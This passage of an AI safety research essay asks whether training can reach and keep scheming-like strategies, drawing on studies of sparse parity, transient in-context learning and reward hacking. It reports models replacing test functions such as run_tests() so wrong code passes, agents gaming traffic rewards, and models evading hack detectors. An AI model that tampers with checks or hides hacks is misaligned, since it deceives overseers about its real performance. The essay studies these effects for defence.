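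A simplified network from the same paper makes the timing easy to calculate. It divides 54 inputs into six groups of nine, with one relevant bit in each, then takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the six sums together. If every weight starts at 1, the average gradient changes only the six relevant weights. Each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other five, so their common value v grows at a rate of v⁵.

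| Value of each relevant weight | Share of the time to perfect accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50.02% |
| 1.9 | 92% | 50.02% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 56% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 82% |
| just over 8 | 100% | 100% |

The relevant weights grow throughout training, but they start to affect accuracy only when each is large enough to outweigh the other eight weights in its group. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-weight product that Varma and colleagues used to explain the delay in grokking, but with six factors instead of two.

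Barak and colleagues also saw this growth in ordinary training runs. They tracked the largest change in any single weight from its starting value. This measure rose steadily while the loss was flat, and it behaved differently when they trained on meaningless labels. Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, it can be computed without knowing the solution in advance, but it does not show which solution the network will reach.

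Loss plateaus in small transformers can hide similar progress. Gopalani and Hu (2025) found in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* that attention, the mechanism that selects which parts of the input to use, was already improving before the loss fell. The networks also produced repetitive output during the plateau, as did the language models Pythia and OLMo early in pretraining.

The task doesn't always produce a plateau. In wide networks with a different activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output), the error began to fall almost immediately.

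### What each additional part costs

Training time in these experiments grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. This is close to a known limit for learners that receive only averages over the examples, each with a fixed amount of error. Such a learner needs on the order of nᵏ averages to find the hidden set. Kou, Gu and colleagues essentially reached this limit in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024), using a version of gradient descent that relies mainly on the sign of each gradient. Their method needs about nᵏ⁻¹ examples, each of which supplies a gradient for all n inputs.

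For n = 50, going from three relevant bits to six multiplies the number of candidate sets by about 811. It multiplies nᵏ⁻¹ by 125,000, leaving aside factors that depend only on k.

Barak and colleagues found that the favourable scaling exponent got worse on larger problems. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, then proved that the gradient in standard two-layer networks shrinks exponentially with the number of relevant bits. When that number is large, training with a little added noise is almost indistinguishable from a random walk.

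According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), a network with on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ units can identify any set of k bits from a single round of gradients. A single neuron can also do this if the gradients are precise enough. A larger model or more precise gradients may therefore shorten a plateau that seems unlikely to end in a small experiment.

### Two lessons for the reachability claim

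Sparse parity should be a nearly ideal case for the reachability claim, because no proper subset of the parts has any predictive value, yet small networks still solve it. The claim is still literally true, since the average gradient rewards each step, but the reward can be far too small to see on a loss curve. A long flat stretch is therefore poor evidence that training can make no further progress.

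The other lesson favours the defenders. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, a simplified model that can represent parity. They proved that, from any imperfect setting of the weights, some continuous path leads to a lower loss without the loss rising along the way. But for the parity of all n bits, they found a point where the landscape is so flat that, with 32 bits, moving a small distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r¹⁷. At r = 0.1, that is a constant times 10⁻¹⁷. Carlsmith was right to worry that paths of small improvements may be common in high-dimensional spaces, but such a path can be far too slow for any real training run to follow.

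In reinforcement learning, even the faint signal can disappear. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that when a model is trained on automatically checked answers, a strategy that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A language model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, but a low enough probability has the same effect in practice.

### Intermediate steps shorten the distance

Training time depends less on the total number of bits the network must learn than on how many it must learn at once. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) defines the leap as the largest number of new bits the network must learn at once. Suppose the target is the sum of three terms: bit 1, the product of bits 1 and 2, and the product of bits 1, 2 and 3. Learning bit 1 already reduces the error, and each later term adds only one new bit, so the leap is 1. The product of the three bits alone has a leap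 of 3. The paper conjectures that the leap determines training time in general and proves supporting results for some families of targets.

Showing the network intermediate answers has a similar effect. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained only on the final answer got 66 percent of parities right on 8-bit inputs and 50 percent on longer ones. When the transformers were also trained on the running answers, 15 of 18 runs reached at least 99.7 percent. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a staged curriculum can first teach a transformer the intermediate steps and then remove them, leaving a model that computes the parity internally. Training on final answers alone would have been very unlikely to produce this strategy.

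Pretraining can supply these steps by accident. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 50-bit parity problems, a quarter with worked solutions and the rest with only the answer. When the researchers always took the model's most probable output, its answers were short and no better than chance, even after millions of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100 percent almost immediately, and the responses grew from one step to 50.

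The model already had the strategy that it seems to invent suddenly. When the researchers sampled responses in proportion to their probability, about a quarter were long and correct, so reward only had to make them more common. Anyone who checked only the model's most probable output would have missed the strategy.

Easier tasks can also help a model learn harder ones when reward depends only on the final answer. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified transformer that the gradient becomes exponentially small once a problem requires too many steps. If training includes problems of gradually increasing length, mastering one length makes the next learnable. If the lengths are far apart, the model spends a long time on a plateau before each sudden jump. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to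 Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result on a task of following a chain of links. Their model learned to follow the chain step by step when training included enough short examples, but otherwise its behaviour barely changed even after exponentially long training.

### How far the analogy goes

Parity is hard to learn partly because its input bits are fair coin flips. If each bit is instead 1 with 60 percent probability, and three bits matter, the label is odd 52 percent of the time when a given relevant bit is 1 and 48 percent when it is 0. A learner can use this difference to identify the relevant bits one at a time. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, proved that a random shift like this typically lets a two-layer network learn any function of a few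 bits from about n² examples. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) calls the usual hardness result "extremely brittle" for this reason.

Real training data is very different from a set of fair coin flips, so each part of a complex strategy probably has some small effect on reward by itself, which could be negative or positive. Half-formed scheming might waste effort or get caught, and training would then push against it, whereas a partly learned parity barely raises the network's loss.

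Nobody knows what n and k would be for scheming. Carlsmith's description has three main ingredients, but each might consist of many parts, and a large model has far more than 50 features that training could combine. However, each part that develops for other reasons, as situational awareness probably would, lowers k, which is the most important factor in the parity task, because the model then has fewer parts left to learn together.

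The task also has no bearing on the persistence claim, because the only strategy the network gives up is guessing.

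## In-context learning: a strategy that appears and is then replaced

Researchers can only test the persistence claim (that early traits survive later training) on a network that already has a working strategy and keeps training on the same data. Small transformers that learn from examples in their prompt meet both conditions.

In-context learning means using information in the prompt to do a task, without any change to the weights. If a prompt reads "a glorp is red, a fim is blue, a glorp is", a language model can answer "red" even if the word "glorp" never appeared in its training text. In-weights learning means using information stored in the weights during training, as when a model completes "the capital of France is". Either strategy works on a task if each item always has the same label and the prompt always includes a labelled example of the item being asked about, because the network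 can copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights.

### Induction heads

Much of what researchers know about the mechanism of in-context learning concerns induction heads. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached another "Mrs". Treating each name as one token, two heads in different layers work together:

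1. A head in an earlier layer stores at each token a record of the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" now holds the information that "Mrs" came before.
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for positions whose stored predecessor is "Mrs", and finds "Dursley".
3. This later head, the induction head, copies "Dursley" forward and makes it more probable as the next token.

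The procedure works for any repeated pair, including random tokens, but it can also lead to wrong predictions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) tested models on the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models got worse at predicting "Potter" once induction heads had formed.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this advantage rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (natural-logarithm units of loss) in models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, which was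 only 1 or 2 percent of the way through training for the large models. The advantage then stayed about the same for the rest of training, whatever the model's size.

The agreement across sizes is striking but only roughly measured. Olsson and colleagues saved the larger models only each time the number of steps doubled, so the window is about as wide as the gap between two snapshots. Their models also saw the same examples in the same order. But Pythia, a family of open models from another developer, behaves similarly. Its induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens.

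The need for two heads in sequence probably explains some of the abruptness. Single-layer models did not make the transition until Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that one head could use the preceding token directly. With the same change, a two-layer model made the transition earlier than before. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In large models, the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning was mostly correlational.

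### A working strategy fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that in-context learning can emerge during training and then disappear. Each prompt showed eight labelled drawings of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could answer by copying their label. The main runs used only 1,600 characters, each with a permanent label, so the network could also memorise the labels.

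To see which strategy the network was using, they gave it prompts in which the labels were 0 and 1, assigned at random so that memory couldn't help. Accuracy on these prompts climbed well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, then slowly sank back, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, and had seen no decline. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

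The prompt always contained the answer, so nothing in the data forced this change. Singh and colleagues guessed that attention never matches two different drawings of a character perfectly, which leaves a little loss that memorization can remove. Deeper networks did not reliably keep the ability for longer. Wider networks and more characters slowed the decline, and moderate weight decay seemed to stop it, at least for as long as training ran. They called the result the opposite of grokking, because the network drifted from the more general method toward stored answers.

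### The hybrid that wins

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the decline in a network small enough to analyze in detail. The network consisted of two layers of attention heads and learned labels for 12,800 characters. Each prompt contained two labelled drawings followed by a query, and one of the drawings showed the same character as the query. The researchers used four kinds of altered prompt to distinguish the possible strategies.

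| Altered prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Labels replaced at random by 0 and 1 | Using the pairings in the prompt |
| Neither the query's character nor its label present | Memory alone |
| Correct label present, but beside a different character | Memory plus the labels on offer |
| The two labels swapped | Which strategy dominates when they disagree |

In-context learning and the strategy that replaced it coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, with the balance gradually shifting toward the replacement. Singh and colleagues called the new strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. The network had learned which label belonged to which character, but could use that knowledge only to choose among the labels in front of it. When the correct label appeared beside the wrong character, the network preferred it to the other label 98.7 percent of the time. On prompts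 that could be answered only from memory, it got just 0.08 percent right even in a run 16 times as long, against 0.008 percent for guessing.

### How the slow strategy helps the fast one

The two strategies share their second layer, where heads find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output. The first layer determines which label they find. During in-context learning, its heads attach each drawing to the label that follows it, as in an ordinary induction circuit. Later, these heads attend to the label itself, and the second layer matches the query to its label from training.

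Singh and colleagues tested this by combining layers from different points in the same training run. Once the second layer had first formed, replacing it with its final version barely changed the network's behaviour. When they kept the first layer from one point and took the rest of the network from later points, it behaved as it had at the earlier point. So the change of strategy happened almost entirely in the first layer.

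The sharing also helps to explain why in-context learning appears before being replaced. When the researchers reassigned the labels in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, the network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when they gave it a fixed second layer from a network that had ended training with the hybrid. That layer might have kept traces of the earlier in-context phase, so they also trained a network on prompts that only the hybrid could solve. Only second layers from the middle of this run, between about 10 and 32 million sequences, let in-context learning form.

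In-context learning therefore emerged more easily when it was not the only strategy that worked. Unlike in sparse parity, one of the parts it needed came from a slower strategy that was rewarded in its own right. Carlsmith's story about scheming has the same structure, in that the ingredients arrive for separate reasons, although a label-copying head is much simpler than a long-term goal.

The hybrid did not depend on in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the preceding token, in-context learning never formed, but the hybrid developed on nearly the same schedule. The early strategy therefore made little difference to where training ended.

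### A downhill route between the strategies

Singh and colleagues also built a small mathematical model of the competition. Suppose that training has already learned the shared parts, and reduce what remains to two numbers: s for the strength of in-context learning and t for the strength of the hybrid, with 1 meaning fully learned. With their settings, the loss becomes roughly

L = ((1 − s)² + 0.1)(1 − t)² + 0.1s²t².

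The first 0.1 is a small error that in-context learning can't remove. The last term is the cost of running both strategies at once.

| In-context learning (s) | Hybrid (t) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.048 |
| 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.041 |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When in-context learning is complete, adding a small amount t of the hybrid reduces the remaining error in proportion to t, while competition increases the loss only in proportion to t². The first small step therefore lowers the loss, which keeps falling along the rest of this route. This case is consistent with the reachability claim.

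If in-context learning could bring the loss to zero by itself, nothing would displace it. Singh and colleagues tried to create that situation by making the matching drawing in the prompt identical to the query. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one.

### What survived

This case counts against the persistence claim more directly than ungrokking, where researchers had to shrink the dataset to make the network lose its algorithm. Here, training replaced a dominant strategy that solved the task, with no change to the data or the objective. The two strategies also gave the same answers on ordinary training prompts and differed only on altered ones, which makes this case closer to the worry about scheming than modular addition is. A small difference in loss decided the outcome, and nobody knows whether an honest model or a schemer would have the lower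 loss.

The second-layer heads persisted, but this would give little reassurance to a developer relying on an early inspection. A developer who checked for label-copying heads would have found them both before and after the change, even though they were part of a different strategy afterward.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether such a decline requires two competing circuits. They used prompts containing points from a linear function, and training drew on a limited set of these functions. Even simple models that cannot build new internal features first generalised to unfamiliar functions and then memorised the training set. They showed mathematically that the general solution was close to the memorised one without its finer details, so the early ability was a stage of incomplete learning.

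They then trained 12-layer transformers on 256 functions and adjusted the set to remove some of the statistical detail that memorising relies on. The transformers generalised throughout the run. This is good evidence for the linear task, but it doesn't account for the layer swaps, which showed heads changing their role. Either account weakens the persistence claim, since the general ability lasts only until training has fitted the data more closely.

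### Replacement in larger language models

No study discussed here found a large language model that lost in-context learning altogether. In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested that ordinary language may delay the loss, because it has a huge number of words and most of them are rare. But researchers have found that in larger models, the mechanism behind an ability can change while the ability remains.

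The best evidence comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. In the seven Pythia models, they appeared around step 16,000, long after induction heads. Many had started as induction heads and lost that behaviour as the new one grew, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. Accuracy on tasks taught by examples kept rising throughout.

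In fully trained models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that did not also act as function-vector heads hurt this accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning the simpler mechanism may help models learn the better one. A head could also do both jobs, and its induction score could fall only because its attention is more divided. Induction heads still mattered for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, so the models had not discarded them.

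Later training can also override a bad early strategy. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models on sentences like "When Anna and Tom met for lunch, Tom handed the menu to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model came to prefer the repeated name, "Tom", and its accuracy fell to 32 percent, well below chance, while its overall loss kept improving. All nine additional runs, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, showed the same dip.

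The models recovered as other heads learned to suppress the repeated name. Scrambling the internal representation of that name's first mention helped the right answer about as much at the end of training as at the low point. This suggests that the old tendency to favor the wrong name remained and that the models had learned to outweigh it.

Late changes in the training data can be more disruptive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked a circuit for the same kind of task in OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. From 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage of pretraining, the circuit scored 50 to 70 percent on a measure of how much the model needed it. After a final stage with a different mix of data, the score was 9 to 13 percent.

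## LeetCode with a loophole: when reward hacking takes over a run

Most of the networks in the earlier cases learned from examples that came with the right answer. A model that learns from reward can also change strategy abruptly, and the new strategy may be a cheat. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards and separately measured how well each agent did at the intended goal.

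In one traffic task, cars joined a highway from a ramp, and the agent controlled the acceleration of some of them. The goal was to keep journeys short, but the agent was rewarded for average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Most of the cars were on the highway and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

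Performance on the intended goal fell in five of the nine cases as networks grew. In four of those, all in the traffic and pandemic settings, it dropped sharply at a certain size, and the agents' behaviour changed with it. Pan and colleagues called these drops phase transitions and warned that extrapolating from visible trends would not catch every hack. However, they compared finished agents of different sizes, each from its own training run, so none of the four transitions was an agent changing course during training. Later experiments with language models did find changes of that kind.

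### Why smooth updates produce a sudden curve

The earlier toy model of two strategies shows how this can happen within one run. Suppose a model uses a hack with probability p and otherwise does the task honestly, and the hack earns Δ more reward on average. Training adjusts the logit of p, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the general rule: a strategy's logit moves at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's average. The hack's advantage is Δ(1 − p), so with learning rate η:

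dz/dt = ηΔp(1 − p)

As in the toy model, p itself then moves at a rate of ηΔp²(1 − p)². The update is slow when p is small because the model has to produce the hack before training can reward it. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) identified this dependence of learning on the model's own outputs as one of two causes of a kind of plateau in reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the logit moves at a rate proportional to 1 − p, so a small p doesn't slow it.

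The time p takes to move from one value to another is the change in 2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p, in units of 1/(ηΔ). For a rare hack, the last term is by far the largest, so the time before the hack takes off is about 1/p in the same units, where p is its starting value. A hack that starts ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long to take off.

GRPO shortens the wait by dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that with a pass-or-fail reward, each success scores √((1 − p)/p) and each failure scores −√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts that pass. If only the hack passes, the gap between the two scores replaces Δ, and the logit moves at a rate of η√(p(1 − p)). The wait is then about 2/√p, so a hack that starts out a tenth as common takes only about three times as long.

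| Rise in p | Plain reward | Reward divided by standard deviation | Supervised examples of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 43 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 14 | 2.5 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 11 | 13 |

The first column is in units of 1/(ηΔ) and the others are in units of 1/η, so the columns can be compared only by the proportions within them. In going from 0.1 to 90 percent with plain reward, the model spends 97 percent of the time below 10 percent. With normalised reward, it takes about 58 units to reach 10 percent and 11 more to reach 90 percent, so it spends 84 percent of the time below 10 percent. With supervised examples, that share is 27 percent, and the curve has no long flat start.

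The GRPO column underestimates how long rare hacks take to spread, because its formula applies only when every group is large enough to contain some. In groups of 16, a hack with a probability of 0.1 percent is usually missing, and a lone success scores about 3.9 rather than the 32 given by the formula. When the calculation is repeated with groups of 16, the hack takes about 235 updates of the same size to grow from 0.1 to 1 percent, instead of 43. With groups of 64, it takes about 120.

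*Rate or Fate?* found that a hack whose probability starts at exactly zero stays there. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that if the reward barely varies across a model's attempts at a prompt, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even if the attempts are all bad.

### A check with planted words

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a simple test of these formulas. The researchers asked a language model with about a billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They repeated the experiment with words that the model initially used at very different rates.

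The last two columns below give the waits that the formulas predict, scaled so that both match the result for "forgotten".

| Word | Starting frequency | Steps until half of stories used it | Plain reward | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 27 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 51 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 220 | 63 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | just over 100 | 420 | 87 |

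"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent when its run ended at step 100. The square-root rule fits clearly better than the plain one, but still only roughly. The three lowest starting frequencies correspond to one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, so they may be far from the true values.

Prime Intellect concluded that training can find any hack the model sometimes produces, however rare. That is right in principle, but a run can end before a very rare hack becomes common.

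The researchers also found that the variation in the hidden reward peaked within two steps of takeoff. This follows because p(1 − p) is largest when p, the share of outputs that have changed, is one half. The variation is therefore a poor early warning, since about half of the outputs have already changed when it peaks.

### Small changes to the weights, large changes in behaviour

These formulas don't require the hack to resemble the honest strategy. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects everything that follows. Suppose a model that has just finished a program has a 0.1 percent chance of going on to write its own tests. An update that raises this to 0.2 percent may change the weights only slightly, and 998 rollouts in 1,000 still look as they did before. The other two each contain a complete cheat, which training can compare with everything else the model tried.

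The reachability claim requires rewarded steps. In this case, each step is an increase in how often the model uses the whole strategy, so no partial version has to be rewarded. Training changes the weights only slightly, but it can sample any behaviour to which the model gives nonzero probability.

The parts do have to appear together at least once. If a hack needs three parts that are useless alone, and the model produces each one independently in 1 percent of rollouts, all three appear together in one rollout in a million. At 256 rollouts per step, that is about once every 3,900 steps, which is longer than any of the runs described below. But if the model has learned from its training text that the parts belong together, the complete hack may be almost as common as its rarest part. The argument that dangerous strategies have many parts that are useless alone is therefore much less reassuring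 about strategies that the starting model can already write out in full.

### Replacing the tests

Aria Wong and collaborators built a small environment in which a language model discovers a hack of this kind (*Steering RL Training*, 2025). They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 200 steps of GRPO on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles.

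The prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but not that the model can replace this function by defining its own with the same name. A model that does this can pass with a wrong answer, for example by writing a test function that returns without checking anything. In other rollouts, the model checked only the easy examples from the problem statement, or wrote incorrect tests to fit its wrong solution.

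Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09 percent of its responses. Each training step used 256 responses, 16 for each of 16 problems, so at that rate such a response would appear about once every four steps. In every run without a countermeasure, reward hacking took over after roughly 80 to 100 steps.

Wong and colleagues then tested the trained models on problems where the test function had one of ten other names. In 79 percent of cases, the models gave a wrong answer and passed by replacing the tests with their own. In another 14 percent, they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

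The very low starting rate of hacking is evidence against the explanation that the model misread the prompt as a request to write tests. Hacking also took over when the prompt explained that the function raises an error if any test fails, though the final rate was only about 21 percent. Confusion may therefore be part of the explanation, but the lower rate comes from a single run.

The model could reach the hack through responses that were already rewarded. A response that solves the problem and also replaces the tests gets the same reward as an honest solution, and it still gets full reward if the solution contains a mistake. On a problem that the model solves one time in five, adding a test function that always passes raises the chance of full reward from 20 percent to nearly 100.

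Rewarding correct answers can also reinforce replacing the tests if the model does both in the same response. Wong and colleagues ran an experiment in which a perfect detector excluded every successful hack from the updates. The model still became more likely to replace the tests alongside correct answers, and its final hacking rate was 0.9 percent. Penalising hacks instead of excluding them kept the rate at about zero.

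Toward the end of some runs, the model shifted from solving the problem and replacing the tests to only replacing the tests. Once replacing the tests works every time, a correct solution adds no reward, so training no longer maintains the habit of producing one. Ungrokking exposed the same weakness in the persistence claim, though there the model lost a general algorithm rather than an honest strategy.

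### What moves the onset

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when this shift happened across 325 training runs. Most runs had the loophole just described, and 20 had a second one, in which the prompt asks for minimalist code that passes the examples in the problem statement, and a program that passes them earns full reward. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and varied the training recipe. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. For the first loophole, they also counted a correct solution as a hack if it came with a harmful test function, so a model may still be solving many problems at onset.

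A higher initial hacking rate did not reliably lead to an earlier onset. In one comparison, the starting model that hacked more often took substantially longer to reach onset. This is consistent with the planted-word results, because Prime Intellect changed only the word in those comparisons, whereas two starting models can also differ in how well they solve the problems honestly.

The starting rate was also a poor guide to which kind of hack would dominate. With the second loophole, most of the early programs that passed only the visible examples were ordinary failed attempts. Programs that stored the expected outputs were much rarer at first but eventually dominated. One of them, for a grid-colouring problem, returned the right number for three grid sizes and zero for all others.

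Even with the same starting model, the onset of hacking varied with the random seed, the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem. The first two effects are easy to explain. The seed affects when the first few hacks appear, and early hacks make later ones more likely. In the formulas above, a lower learning rate stretches the whole curve in proportion, so a run may end before the steep part begins.

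More rollouts per problem could make reward hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the model being more likely to discover a rare hack, which is consistent with the calculation for groups of 16 and 64. A lone success also gets a higher score in a larger group, which contributes to the earlier start.

The order of the problems matters because hacks compete with honest solutions. By Mroueh's formula, if 90 percent of attempts at a problem pass, each passing attempt scores about 0.33, whether it is honest or a hack. If one attempt in 16 passes, and it is a hack, it scores about 3.9. Hard problems therefore promote hacking most, because few honest solutions are rewarded alongside the hacks. In Deng and colleagues' runs, hacking began earlier with easy problems first than with many other orders, possibly because the hard ones were then bunched together at the end.

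Other experiments also suggest that competition matters. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that including easier problems in training can reduce hacking. Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" alongside a list of writing rules. The word took over after 38 steps when the model earned nothing for the writing unless it satisfied every rule, which it almost never did, and after 77 steps when it could improve gradually on seven of the rules. Forbidding the letter "v", which rules out "silver", made the hack more likely to take over, apparently because it also made the honest task harder.

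An honest strategy can also delay a hack for a long time if its reward is nearly as high. In an example from Mei and Osband, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the model starts with probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 percent of choosing them. Ordinary updates first moved it toward the second-best action, and it took more than 7,000 iterations to switch to the best one. With their modified update, which gives little weight to unlikely actions that do badly, the model switched much faster. Such a method would help a model learn from rare correct solutions, but it would presumably speed up rare hacks too.

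### Predicting the onset

Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the onset of hacking before a run starts. For each programming problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that the model solves it, hacks it or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws outcomes, scores them roughly as GRPO would, and adjusts the probabilities for all the problems, because rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. They estimated the strength of these effects from real training runs.

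In their main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset of reward hacking for eight recipes with the larger model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average. The rank correlation between the recipes' predicted and actual order was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67, which shows how much runs of the same recipe differ.

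One of the eight recipes, which had a lower learning rate, makes the average error look slightly better than it should. Both methods predicted its onset with zero error, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the researchers counted such runs as reaching it at the last step. The simulator's average error on the other seven recipes is 12.9 percent.

The predictions were good enough to help delay hacking. Deng and colleagues designed several new problem orders and picked four that looked promising in the simulator. In real training, hacking took over 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orders, or after nearly twice as much training, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. The improvement looks somewhat larger because the standard orders included the one with easy problems first, and hacking still eventually took over with the new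 orders.

The simulator needs a lot of information. The researchers had to run real training on the same pool of problems with the same loophole and use a detector to label every rollout as a hack or not. They also sampled the starting model 1,024 times on each of 992 problems, about a million samples in all. By comparison, an average training run of the larger model used fewer than 50,000 rollouts, based on about 190 steps at the usual 256 rollouts per step.

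### Loopholes that nobody has labelled

All of this requires developers to already know about the loophole. If they don't, they have no detector to measure the hacking rate that the simulator is fitted to. The reward curve doesn't reveal the problem either, because on it a model that has found an unknown loophole looks like one that is getting better at the task.

Developers who know about a loophole can often close it or penalise the model for using it, which is better than predicting when it will matter. Deng and colleagues reply that complex environments are increasingly hard to repair and that penalties can teach a model to hide its hacks. Wong, Engels and Nanda did find that models can learn to evade highly accurate detectors. These difficulties are a good reason to want predictions about known hacks, but they don't make those predictions apply to unknown ones.

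A lower learning rate or fewer rollouts per problem would probably delay a rare hack whether or not anyone had noticed it. But both can slow honest learning, and without an estimate of the hack's starting probability, nobody can tell whether the delay will last until the end of the run. Sampling the starting model helps only if someone recognises the hack. If the hack is as rare as the one in the LeetCode environment, a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,300 samples, and a single strange test function is easy to dismiss as a mistake.

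Unnoticed flaws are a practical problem in large training runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, reward hacks and misconfigured environments had begun to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and its detectors had missed some flawed environments.

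In February, Anthropic had also discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They caught the behaviour because it was odd enough to stand out, but by then the model had already learned it.

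## Rewriting the tests: a hack that fails, disappears and returns in another form

In the LeetCode runs described so far, models mostly tried to solve the problems before they switched to hacking. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reports a different sequence. Two small models replaced the tests from the start but gained little, turned to solving the problems honestly, and then went back to replacing the tests in a way that worked. Anyone who inspected the models during the honest period might have thought that training had fixed the problem.

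### The three phases

The models were Phi-4-mini-instruct, with about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with about 3 billion. Wu and Tang chose them because both were released just before reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers became a standard part of post-training, so any hacking was more likely to come from the new training than to be left over from earlier training.

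Wu and Tang trained both models with GRPO for 200 steps of 256 rollouts each, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. They deliberately let the models' code overwrite the function that runs the tests, but never prompted the models to do so. Both models went through the same three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds.

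1. **Steps 0 to 10.** In many rollouts, the model wrote its own version of the test function. It contained real checks, which the model's own solution usually failed, so most of these rollouts earned little.
2. **Steps 10 to 25.** The model turned away from replacing the tests and tried to solve the problems. It rarely succeeded, because the problems were too hard for it.
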